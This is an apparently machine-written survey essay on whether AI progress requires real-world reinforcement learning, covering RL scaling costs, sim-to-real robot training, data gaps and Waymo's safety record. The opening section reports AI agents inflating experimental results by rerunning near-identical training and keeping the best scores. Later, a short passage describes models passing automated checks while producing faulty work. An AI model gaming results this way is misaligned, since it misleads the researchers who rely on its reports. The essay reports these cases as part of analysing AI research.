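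None of this amounts to automated research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested that for the research group Epoch AI. They gave two agents 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a new technique for the later stages of training a language model. The benchmark was a recent human paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the paper's improvement on a generous reading, or 15% after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved none of it. Newer models also fell short of the paper's result, even though they had probably seen the paper in training.

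When they stopped making progress, both agents also exaggerated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If scores vary randomly from run to run, the best of ten identical runs will on average be about one and a half standard deviations above the true mean, so a useless method can look good. The test covers a single invention, and the models have since had successors. Still, it shows how a company could double its pace without automating its researchers, by having agents do much of the coding and monitoring while people supply most of the ideas and check the results.

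### The cost of scaling RL

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that RL is a very inefficient way to turn computing power into ability. He compared two charts of scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, that OpenAI had published with its first reasoning model, o1. When the model used 100 times as much computing power at run time, its score rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times as much for RL, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, getting from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL. Data on OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, fitted this estimate, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% as RL increased 10,000 times.

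Ord then estimated how much more RL it would take to match the gain from one generation of GPT models to the next. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much computing power for pretraining, the initial training on recorded data. Earlier research suggests that getting the same benefit from thinking at run time takes about 1,000 times as much of it. RL needs twice as many factors of ten as run-time thinking does, so matching one generation would take about 1,000,000 times as much RL.

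This was affordable while RL was a small part of the total cost. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, raising it to 10% adds only about 9% to the total. But once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by (1 + 10)/2, or 5.5. Ord thought the leading companies were probably near that point, and concluded that progress would be slower than many people expected.

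So far progress has been faster. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and companies turned to RL. The timing doesn't prove that RL was responsible. In another analysis, Epoch AI notes that companies also let models think for longer in the same months, and one of the four measures it examined shows no acceleration. At Anthropic, the faster growth that METR measured began in October 2025, the month Ord published the argument.

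Ord's slopes could still be right, although they come from a few charts of one benchmark with the numbers on the horizontal axis removed. They describe only what more computing power achieves with a given method. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration at Anthropic. Better methods, which Ord's calculation leaves out, could have made up for RL's inefficiency.

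RL's inefficiency is also a poor argument for moving it into the physical world. Ord estimates that RL gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computing power as next-token prediction does. In the median example, the model writes a program of several hundred tokens and gets back a single pass or fail. A robot that gets one pass or fail per attempt has the same problem, and each attempt takes longer and costs more.

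### Patel's dilemma

In December 2025, Patel asked why AI companies were spending so much on teaching models particular skills. A supply chain had grown up to build RL environments in which models practise using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that if they won't, human-level AI isn't close.

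Patel's example is a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner replied that a model could easily be trained to do this. Patel thinks the researcher missed why people are worth employing, which is that they don't need one training programme built for the way a particular laboratory prepares its slides and another for the next small task. Most jobs contain many such tasks, and they change from day to day.

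One answer is that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy of the model relearn it for each customer. Patel accepts this for browsers and terminals, but says people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company. A simpler answer is that even if models will learn on the job in a few years, an AI developer can earn money from trained skills until then, so paying for Excel lessons is weak evidence about when the developer expects that to happen.

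A commenter on Patel's essay suggests that models may not need to change their weights to learn on the job. Practice in enough different environments might make them generally able to handle new situations, much as pretraining gave them common sense. An agent would then work out each job as it went along and keep notes in its files. For the macrophages, the biologist could put twenty labelled slides and a few remarks into the model's input. That could well be enough for a judgement people can explain or illustrate. The approach is less promising for a skill built up over thousands of small corrections, because the notes would have to capture what the expert can't put into words.

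The remaining argument is that RL in software only has to produce a good AI researcher, which can then discover how to learn from experience. Patel finds it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. The commenter replies that the system doesn't have to solve it alone. If agents did nearly all the coding and helped to analyse experiments, the remaining work might take 1 to 3 years instead of 5 to 15.

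That would be a fivefold speed-up, whereas METR's central estimate for one company is about twofold. But METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, so a fivefold speed-up may be possible, and Patel has since moved to much shorter timelines. The commenter is right that tools can speed up research without being able to do all of it. How much time they save, though, depends on how much of the work is coding and analysis, and Owen and Bye's agents did worst at the part that needed a new idea.

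### Beyond what software can check

Thane Ruthenis, an independent alignment researcher, predicted in March 2025 that the gains from this kind of RL wouldn't generalise much beyond fields where answers are easy to verify. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, has worried about "slop", work that looks right but isn't. The two concerns are related because a model rewarded for whatever passes a check may learn to satisfy the checker without producing correct work, and in a field without a good checker, nobody will quickly notice.

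The code that passed METR's tests but failed its review is an example, and so are the inflated results in Epoch AI's experiment. The usual measures of progress can't settle the question, because they have the same limitation. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's benchmark, like most others, consists of well-defined, self-contained tasks that are easy to verify. METR's estimate for Anthropic is also limited to well-specified tasks. A model could double its rate of progress on all of these tasks while improving much more slowly at managing a project.

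There is some evidence of transfer, though. METR (2026) reports that recent models seem to speed up software developers in their ordinary work, which early 2025 models failed to do in its trial. The research tasks at OpenAI were also real work that staff wanted done. Ruthenis's prediction looks too pessimistic if it means that models will fail whenever they leave their training environments. But these examples are close to the training, since the models were trained to write code and then used to write code. They don't show that a model trained on code will be good at calming an angry customer, let alone at physical work such as fitting a plug.

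### Postponing the need and removing it

A company that sells coding agents can put off real-world RL for years, as long as there is enough valuable work that software can check. The first two premises are well supported. The claim that real-world RL can be avoided altogether is much stronger, because it requires either that skills learned in software carry over to physical and social work or that automated researchers find a substitute for practice.

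Patel's own account of robotics gives some support to the second route. People can learn to do useful work with today's robots by remote control after very little training. Patel infers that robotics is mainly an algorithms problem, in which case faster research on algorithms is what it needs. But these operators have handled objects since infancy, so the example shows that the hardware is good enough, not how much practice a better algorithm would need. Language models can already control some robots without retraining, though that too shows only a possible starting point for learning.

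Faster research also can't shorten the time that physical trials take. If a fraction p of a robotics project is work that AI speeds up s times, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If half the work is in software and that half goes five times as fast, the whole project goes about 1.7 times as fast. Even if the software work took no time, the project would go only twice as fast. If nine-tenths of the work is in software, as Patel's view of robotics might suggest, the same fivefold speed-up makes the project about 3.6 times as fast. Automated research could help most by finding algorithms that need fewer trials, because they would shorten the physical work as well.

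The commenter's most ambitious proposal would still use real-world experience. Thousands of copies of a model would work together like a company, talking to customers, finding out which skills were missing, building training environments for them and updating the shared model. The group might need 1,000 times as much data as a person, but could still learn a new job faster because so many copies would be collecting it. If the updates rewarded what real customers accepted, this would be real-world RL. The commenter says the group couldn't learn to win a war this way, because it can't send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

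## The case that simulation can replace most real interaction

A simulator can run a thousand copies of an agent in identical situations and reset them all a moment later, which makes simulated practice far faster than physical practice. The robotics researcher Kyle Vedder argues in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (2026) that robots will learn first by imitation and then by RL in simulators.

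### Vedder's agenda

Vedder bases the forecast on the history of language models. Until about 2023, developers trained ever larger models to imitate text from the web. Then they became more selective about the text and paid people to write expert examples. Since 2024 they have turned to RL, which Vedder says now uses most of the training compute.

Language models needed RL because training by imitation left them with faults. A model trained to predict the next token scores better when it guesses confidently than when it says it doesn't know, because the guess looks more like the right answer. Early chat models also treated their own earlier mistakes as evidence. RL scores the final answer, so a model that makes a false claim and can't recover from it scores poorly.

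Vedder puts robot learning somewhere between the first two of these stages. Robots have no equivalent of the web to learn from, so companies collect demonstrations and then improve the policy with DAgger, a method in which a person supplies the right action for situations the policy has reached. Vedder thinks people can't keep doing this for every new task until the robot is reliable. He expects "Real to (Traditional) Sim to Real" to win. In this approach, engineers build a simulation of a real scene, train the policy in it, and then run the trained policy on the real robot. A traditional simulator calculates what happens from programmed physics, whereas a world model is a neural network that has learned to predict it.

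The comparison with language models is convincing about the limits of imitation, since robots that only copy recordings also have trouble recovering from their own mistakes. It is less convincing about RL, because a coding agent can run real programs, while a robot simulator only approximates a workshop. Vedder's agenda will work only if the simulator is accurate enough or policies can learn to tolerate its errors.

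### Two transition functions

A transition function, written P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each possible next state s′ when an agent takes action a in state s. The simulator has one and the world has another. The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between them for the same state and action:

P_sim(s′ | s, a) ≠ P_real(s′ | s, a)

Suppose a plug has landed on the socket's bevelled rim, which slopes at 25 degrees, and the arm presses straight down. The plug slides into the hole if the coefficient of friction is below the tangent of the slope, about 0.47. If the simulator assumes 0.4 and the real value is 0.5, the same push succeeds in the simulator and fails on the real robot. Pressing harder doesn't help, because friction grows in proportion to the force.

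Cameras add another gap between simulation and reality, because a rendered image never looks quite like a photograph. But some simulation errors are harmless. *Discussion and Open Problems*, part of a website on the reality gap in robotics, distinguishes the reality gap from the performance gap, which is how much worse a policy does on the real robot than in simulation, and treats the performance gap as more important in practice.

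That helps Vedder's case, but engineers can't be sure in advance which errors will matter. RL reinforces whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong.

### Four remedies

Engineers can randomise what they don't know. In each simulated episode the software draws new values for friction, mass, lighting and so on, and training looks for a policy with a high average score:

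J_random(π) = E_ξ[ J(π, ξ) ]

Here ξ (xi) is the set of values drawn, and J(π, ξ) is the policy's score in a simulator with those values. If friction is drawn evenly from between 0.3 and 0.6, pressing straight down on the rim fails in more than 40% of episodes. Wiggling the plug until it drops in might succeed in nearly all of them, so training would favour wiggling. The policy then has a harder task to learn, and it may still fail if the real friction is 0.8.

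Engineers can also measure the real machine and set the simulator to match, which is called system identification. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, measured the friction, inertia and delay in their arm's joints, then randomised the simulator's settings around those values. Choi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds*, found this largely unnecessary. Once the controller compensated for gravity, their arm reached the commanded positions accurately enough in both the simulator and the real world. But their robot only had to pick things up and put them down, which needs less accurate simulated physics than fitting parts together.

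A third remedy uses information that is available only in simulation. Engineers first train a teacher policy that receives the exact position of every object. This makes RL easier because the teacher doesn't also have to learn to interpret images. A student policy then learns to produce the teacher's actions from camera images, the only input it will have on the real robot.

Finally, engineers can fine-tune the policy on real data, which requires some real interaction, though perhaps only a little. Choi and colleagues warn that training on a few real scenes can leave a broadly trained model working only in those scenes.

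### Why walking transfers better than handling objects

In 2025, the robotics company Figure used simulation to train a humanoid robot to walk. It gathered what it called years' worth of simulated demonstrations in a few hours, and the real robot walked without further changes, as Lee recounts in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (2026). Paxton (2026), introducing *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, writes that RL has brought large gains in whole-body control of humanoids but no strong results yet in manipulating objects, because manipulation tasks are hard to simulate accurately.

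Walking also involves contact forces, so simulators can evidently handle some of them. But the designers know the shape and weight of the robot's legs, and the floor is usually hard and wide. A foot that lands a centimetre off target still holds the robot up, and the next step can correct the error. A connector with a tolerance of 0.3 millimetres allows far less error. A small error in the simulated friction can determine whether a part slides or jams, and every new object has its own shape, weight and surface.

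### Starting in the middle of a task

Yin and colleagues tried to use RL for such tasks in simulation without demonstrations. An untrained arm almost never screws in a table leg by accident, so their method, OmniReset, begins many episodes with some of the work already done. Before training, the software calculates 1,000 ways to grip the object. It also creates half-finished assemblies by placing the object in its final position and knocking it loose with small random forces. An episode can then begin with the gripper far from the object, right beside it, or holding it in mid-air, or with the object nearly in place. The policy first learns to succeed from starts near the goal, then from starts farther away.

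Besides being faster, simulation can start thousands of episodes with a leg already half screwed in, which would be hard to do in a laboratory. Rival methods given 100 demonstrations struggled when the object could lie anywhere in a 40 by 30 centimetre area, while OmniReset succeeded consistently.

The researchers then trained students on 80,000 simulated episodes, without any practice on a real robot, and ran them on a real arm with three cameras.

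| Task | Teacher, simulated | Student, simulated | Student, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 95% | 55% | 85% |
| Screwing in a table leg | 94% | 44% | 56% |
| Inserting a drawer | 90% | 84% | 15% |

The real-world percentages match 35 successes in 41 attempts, 31 in 55 and 8 in 52. For the peg and the leg, the largest drop in success was between teacher and student, inside the simulator, so the gap between simulation and reality did not cause it. The peg student did better on the real arm than in simulation, perhaps because the lighting and cameras varied more in the simulated tests than on one real bench.

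The gap was largest for the drawer, which was the student's best task in simulation and its worst in reality. The simulated teacher had learned to flip the drawer over repeatedly and push it into the cabinet instead of gripping it firmly. This trick depends on exactly how the drawer tips and slides, which could explain why it transferred so badly.

A policy trained by imitation on 100 real demonstrations succeeded only about 2% of the time on each task. But 100 demonstrations is few compared with 80,000 episodes, so the comparison favors the simulated training. The peg student also inserted the peg only 22% of the time without dropping it and trying again, which is far from reliable work at one prepared task (threshold A).

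These results are hard to reconcile with the most optimistic claims for simulators built from real scenes. World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026) reported that policies trained entirely in simulation worked on a range of robots and tasks, and that the company's simulations predict which policies will do better on hardware. Yin and colleagues' simulator, by contrast, would have ranked the drawer first. World Labs may have better simulations. In one of its tests, a simulated and a real two-armed robot carried out the same recorded movements to pack a box, and the objects moved in closely matching ways. This is better evidence than a success rate because it compares the simulated and real transition functions directly. But the test covers one sequence of movements, and World Labs chose which example to show.

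### A hundred generated rooms

Choi and colleagues worked on the variety of simulated scenes instead of dexterity. They used other AI models to do most of the work of designing objects and backgrounds. A language model turned an instruction such as "put the pen in the pen holder" into a layout, and a 3D generator produced the objects and the room. They made 100 scenes this way. They then used RL in those scenes to further train a vision-language-action model that had learned from recordings of real robots. This training took five days on eight graphics processors and rewarded the model only for success.

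After RL training, the model's success rate in simulation rose from 9.7% to 79.8%. On a real arm with a single webcam, it rose from 21.7% to 75%, over 120 attempts with each version of the model. Most of the improvement came from fewer clumsy errors, such as missed grasps and dropped objects. Although no screwdriver had appeared in the RL scenes, the trained model put one in the right place in half its attempts, while the original model failed every time.

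They also varied how many scenes the model practised in, and tested it on 50 others:

| Training scenes | Success in those scenes | Success in unseen scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 53% |
| 3 | 89% | 61% |
| 10 | 87% | 72% |
| 25 | 84% | 78% |
| 50 | 81% | 78% |

A robot that practises at one real bench corresponds to the first row. It may do very well there and much worse in the workshop next door. This is the best argument for simulation when the goal is a robot that copes with unfamiliar places (threshold B), because building 25 real kitchens for every task is impractical. The gains level off at about 25 scenes, but that may be because total training stayed the same, so each scene got less.

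The experiment covers only picking up and placing objects, and it varies how things look much more than how they behave. It also started from a model trained on real recordings. So it supports Vedder's order of imitation first, then simulated RL, but doesn't show that simulation could have replaced the recordings.

### Simulators that learn

Simulating rope or a pile of small objects with programmed physics is laborious. Engineers often have to specify the shapes, friction and contact by hand, as Robohub's *Interactive world simulator for robot policy training and evaluation* explains. A world model learns these effects from recordings instead. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues trained one on robots grasping mugs, routing rope, packing boxes and sweeping piles. The model compresses the camera image into a short code, predicts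 the next code from the robot's action, and turns the prediction back into an image. They use it to produce training data for policies and to estimate how well a policy will do on the real robot.

Each prediction becomes part of the input for the next one, so errors can build up. Suppose every prediction adds an error of ε to an object's position, and each step multiplies the existing error by k. After n steps the error is

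eₙ = ε(1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹)

Wang and colleagues' model makes 15 predictions a second, so ten seconds take 150 steps. With ε at 0.1 millimetres and k at 1, the error reaches 15 millimetres if every step errs in the same direction, but typically only a little over 1 millimetre if the directions are random. If k is 1.02, as it might be for an object about to tip over, errors in the same direction add up to about 92 millimetres. If k is 0.95, they never add up to more than 2 millimetres. For k to be below 1, something has to pull the object back towards the same place, such as the sides of a bowl or a policy that keeps correcting its aim.

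The model generates ten minutes of video, or 9,000 steps, which Wang and colleagues describe as stable and accurate. This is impressive because early errors could have ruined the picture long before then. But a stable picture can still show a plug half a millimetre out of place. Developers can limit the effect of such errors by starting each simulated episode from a real recorded state and stopping it early, but then the policy gets less practice at long tasks.

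The 2026 lecture slides *ESE6510 Beyond Policy Gradients* support Vedder's preference for traditional simulators. They conclude that good simulation engineering and reward design currently work much better than models learned from real data, which work poorly with camera images and on tasks that are hard to reset. According to Paxton, powerful world models also often require too much computation to train a policy in. Joseph Amigo and Rooholla Khorrambahkt, whose work Paxton presents, use a large world model to generate the episodes and a small one to calculate how the policy should change. If this works widely, computation will be less of a problem, but the small model will still have to predict contact accurately.

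### Practice worlds for language agents

Real attempts can be expensive for language agents too. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) proposes that agents practise in a world model in those cases.

For an agent learning to change airline bookings, practice on the live website costs money, and nobody can reset a cancelled flight. A second language model could simulate the website by predicting the page that follows each click. The agent could then make thousands of mistakes for the price of the computing power. But if the model predicts a refund where the real airline issues a voucher, the agent learns the wrong lesson, as the arm did with the wrong friction.

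The early experience method lets an agent learn more from each real or sandboxed interaction. At each point in a recording of an expert's actions, the agent also tries actions of its own and stores the results. It then learns to predict these results, or to explain in words why the expert's choice led to a better one. The method needs no reward, which helps on websites that don't show whether a task succeeded. It still needs an environment that responds to the agent's actions, so it reduces the need for scoring more than the need for interaction.

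Lee thinks gaps of this kind explain why AI has changed programming and mathematics much more than law, architecture or sales. A simulated client isn't much like a real one. This explanation fits the pattern, though it's hard to separate from a simpler one, which is that software can check code but not legal advice.

### Levine's objection to surrogate data

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, the company behind Amin and colleagues' laundry-folding robot, argues that substitutes for experience on the real robot are a useful supplement to real data but a poor replacement for it. *Sporks of AGI*, an essay by Levine, calls these substitutes surrogate data and includes simulators, videos of people and recordings from hand-held grippers among them. Each kind overlaps with reality only in part. Larger models are better at distinguishing surrogate data from real data, so they can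 learn one way of acting for the simulator and another for the world, which shrinks the useful overlap. Engineers can hide the differences from the model, but that also hides details it needs.

Choi and colleagues' model is a counterexample to the strong version. It was a large model that did all its RL in simulation, and its real-world success rate more than tripled. But it had learned from real robots first, which is the order Levine recommends. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that a model has to get good at using real data before it can make good use of simulation. He compared a trainee pilot, who uses a simulator to prepare for flying real passengers, with someone who only wants to win a flying game. A model that trains on both kinds of data has no information about which one matters.

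Readers of the essay raised two good objections. One pointed out that tennis players build most of their skill in drills, so the question is how much real play they need on top. Another suggested testing the shrinking overlap directly by training a series of robot models on a growing share of synthetic data to see whether they get worse on real tasks.

Levine's deeper argument in the interview is that a system can't learn anything new about the world from experience it invents, although it can use that experience to rehearse and compare alternatives. This is true, but rehearsal can be very useful. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess without learning anything new about the rules. If engineers can write down enough of the physics, a robot could gain skill in the same way.

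Sutton and Javed's objection to synthetic data in the Sequoia Capital interview still partly holds, since somebody has to put those facts about the real world into the simulator. But the amount of real data needed can be small. Yin and colleagues calibrated their cameras and measured their robot arm's joints, and their peg policy then usually succeeded on the real arm without any practice on it.

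## The case that the real world will keep progress slow

Yin and colleagues' peg policy needed very little real-world data, but it performed only one task on one bench. Researchers who expect slow progress doubt that robots can pick up thousands of skills this way, especially skills that depend on touch. They also think safety will limit how fast machines can learn on the job.

### A hundred thousand years of data

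Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, measures the shortage of robot data in years. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train large vision-language models. The largest robot dataset reported by then held about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had collected in less than a year. At that rate, robots would need about 100,000 years to catch up.

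Goldberg's estimate of 100,000 years is easy to check for text. Someone who read 250 words (about 330 tokens) a minute without stopping would read 17 trillion tokens in that time. The biggest models train on tens of trillions, according to *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026), so the estimate is if anything a little low.

Robots need to learn from recordings that pair video with the motor commands that produced each movement. Most of this data comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot by remote control. Goldberg points out in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that eight hours of this work produces eight hours of data. Potter adds that operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, and that only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

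Goldberg doesn't expect video or simulation to fill the gap soon. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but recovering the exact three-dimensional movements of fingers from flat images is extremely difficult. He also thinks simulators model contact too inaccurately, since an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

The 100,000-year wait assumes that robots need as many years of data as language models do. Nobody has shown this, and a year of reading has little in common with a year of folding towels. Amin and colleagues' laundry-folding robot started with only a few years' worth of demonstrations. The 100,000-year figure also assumes that collection never speeds up. If the amount collected doubled every year, robots would have as much data as language models within 17 years.

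Goldberg wants data collection to speed up too. He recommends using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then letting them gather data while they work. He has a commercial interest in this advice because he co-founded Ambi Robotics, which takes this approach with its package-sorting robots.

### Touch

Rodney Brooks, who has been building robots since the 1970s, thinks most companies are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he explains that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text only after people had found ways to record and transmit them. For example, telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a voice signal a listener needs, and speech recognition software builds on their work. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record, store and play back touch.

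Figure and Tesla have said they will train humanoid robots on video of people's hands, but Brooks thinks such video leaves out too much of what the hands are doing. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, about 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Brooks describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips have been numbed with an anaesthetic, and she fumbles, drops matches and takes about four times as long.

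She did light the match, though, and she could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her fingers. So the films show that touch makes handling faster and more reliable, but they don't show how much touch a robot needs. Yin and colleagues' peg policy had only cameras on the real arm. It usually succeeded but often dropped the peg first, which may be similar fumbling.

Brooks's argument is strongest against learning from video and much weaker against real-world RL. An arm that practises on a real socket can learn from its own force sensors, as Liu and colleagues' arm did, so nobody has to record human touch. If Brooks is right, physical practice and better hands both matter more. According to *Fifty Failures a Day* (2026), an essay by an investor at the venture capital firm AirTree, the robotics company 1X has given its home robot fingertips that measure how hard something presses,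 where, and whether it pulls sideways.

### Learning where mistakes are expensive

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect slow progress even if the algorithms are excellent. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero. Both improved through a loop in which a better system gathered better data, which improved the system further. This took a few hours for AlphaZero but over two decades for cars, because safety limited how much the driving could expand from one round to the next.

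They expect similar delays elsewhere. Much of the knowledge in an organisation isn't written down, so an agent may have to learn it separately in each company, and privacy rules may stop companies from pooling what their agents learn. Some knowledge also requires experiments on people, from drug trials to tests of economic policy, and societies won't let AI developers expand those quickly.

One of their examples is a sepsis prediction program from the company Epic. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so the tests included a clue that wouldn't be there when the prediction mattered.

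Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people take decades to adopt a new technology. Electricity did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their factories around it. This is relevant to when robots will do a large share of the world's work, but it has little bearing on how fast a robot can learn.

The argument that agents will learn slowly in the real world is good where mistakes do serious harm and simulators are poor. It doesn't apply to Cursor Tab, which can learn from real programmers because a bad code suggestion does almost no harm. Booking travel falls between these cases. Narayanan and Kapoor say that even there, mistakes are expensive enough to make learning from them difficult. But a company can refund a wrong booking, so the limit there is mostly money.

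### Why rare failures are expensive to find

Suppose a robot arm fails at inserting a plug with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it gets through n attempts without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, statisticians usually look for the rate at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

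(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. So np ≈ 3, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 attempts without a failure, the arm might still fail once in 100. To show that it fails less than once in 10,000, the engineers need about 30,000 clean attempts, which takes three weeks around the clock at one a minute. If the arm fails once, they need about 47,000 attempts in total. Strictly speaking, they also have to start again whenever they change the policy, and the result holds only for the conditions they tested.

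How much real-world testing slows progress depends on how reliable the system must be. A warehouse robot with a 95% success rate would fail 50 times in a thousand runs, and *Fifty Failures a Day* puts the rate customers want at 99.9%. Testing for that takes 3,000 runs without a failure, or three days in a warehouse that does a thousand a day. On American roads, by contrast, about 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven. To show that its cars were no worse, a company would need to drive them about 250 million miles without a death.

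### Self-driving cars as a test

The early promises about self-driving cars were badly wrong. In 2016 Ford said it would have driverless cars in a ride-hailing service in 2021, and in 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year.

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had recently completed its first million miles without a human driver when it published an analysis of them (Waymo, 2023). By the end of June 2026 it had driven over 270 million. According to FutureSearch, by late November its cars were covering 6 million driverless miles and making more than half a million trips a week, in 15 metropolitan areas. The number of trips was still well short of the million a week that Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) said it was on a path to reach by the end of 2026.

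The cars are also safe by most measures. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, which implies about three crashes instead of 58. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered 50 million earlier miles in four cities and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police, though the rate in Austin was higher than for human drivers (Benzinga, *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities*, 2026). Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

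Most of the practice seems to have taken place in simulation. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) mentions tens of billions of simulated miles, dozens for every real one. Waymo found that replaying recorded drives wasn't enough, because the other cars in a recording don't react when the Waymo brakes or swerves. In its closed-loop simulator they do, which makes RL possible. The mile counts don't show how much the cars learned from each kind of driving, but the history gives some support to Vedder as well as to the pessimists.

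Even so, rare failures keep turning up. CBS News reported a June 2026 recall in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The problem came back, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. Nobody was hurt, but California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped offering freeway rides everywhere. It then recalled all 4,488 vehicles and was still working on a permanent fix at the end of November.

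Waymo's fleet drives about 6 million miles a week, so that is roughly one incident every 3 million miles. To show that a fix had made such incidents ten times rarer, Waymo would need about 90 million miles without one, or 15 weeks of driving by the whole fleet. It can't gather those miles in the usual way, because California's ban also covers driverless testing. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reported that Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this kind of limit.

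A fix may also fail. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to keep its cars from passing stopped school buses, but most of the violations happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

Driving passengers around a mapped city is a demanding version of threshold A, reliability at one prepared task. Waymo's record shows that a company can reach this threshold even when mistakes can kill people, but that it may take decades, and that some failures appear only after millions of miles. A service can then grow quickly. Waymo's total mileage rose 270-fold in about three and a half years.

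Waymo's record can't show much about threshold B, learning new tasks in unfamiliar places, because Waymo maps each city in detail before opening there and its engineers work on the hardest cases. The record also doesn't settle threshold C, doing a broad range of work at a competitive cost. The cars do one job, and people guide them remotely through unfamiliar situations. In California, the cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

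Two decades is also a poor estimate of how long other robots will take. Driving doesn't require touching objects, so it avoids the contact problems that worry Goldberg and Brooks. But a robot that drops a towel, unlike a car that crashes, does no harm and can try again.

### Replies

A robot can learn some of what it needs from text, images and video of people. A model already trained on text and images can recognize a mug and interpret "put it away", so the robot data mainly has to teach it how to move. Choi and colleagues' model, for example, could sometimes put away a screwdriver, though its practice scenes had never included one. Video of people can teach the order of the steps and roughly where the hands go.

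This answers Goldberg's 100,000 years well but Brooks less well, because text and video don't contain the missing forces. It also doesn't eliminate rare failures. Waymo uses vision-language models to help its cars understand scenes such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. One of Waymo's November recalls followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions and the officer was then briefly hidden from view.

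Fleets are a more direct answer to the data gap. Ten thousand robots working around the clock would collect 100,000 years of experience in ten years. If Waymo's cars average 20 miles an hour, they already collect about 34 years of driving every week. Goldberg reports that Ambi's machines collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting over 100 million packages. But a company can't have a fleet until it builds robots that customers will pay for, and ten thousand robots doing the same job collect much less varied data than the number of years suggests.

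Many jobs also tolerate errors that driving doesn't. Ambi's figures work out to about seven seconds per package. Its machines drop a package a few times an hour, and people help out when they do. Three drops an hour would be about one package in 170. That error rate would be unacceptable in a taxi, but postal and warehouse operators use the machines. Such jobs can reach threshold A much sooner than driving did, and the robots can collect real data while doing paid work. But robots that work close to people, such as a home robot carrying boiling water past a child, have to meet a standard much closer to a taxi's, and their makers would need a very long record of safe trials to show that they do.

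## How much real interaction robots need and how fast it can be gathered

Whether fleets can make up for the shortage of robot data depends on how much practice a skill takes. In 2018, seven robot arms needed about 800 hours of combined practice over four months to learn to pick up objects. In a single day in October 2026, 96 robots practiced packing phones for a combined total of about 660 hours. Other robots have learned a task in about an hour. These figures are hard to compare because the robots had different amounts of human help and some learned broader skills than others.

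### From months to hours

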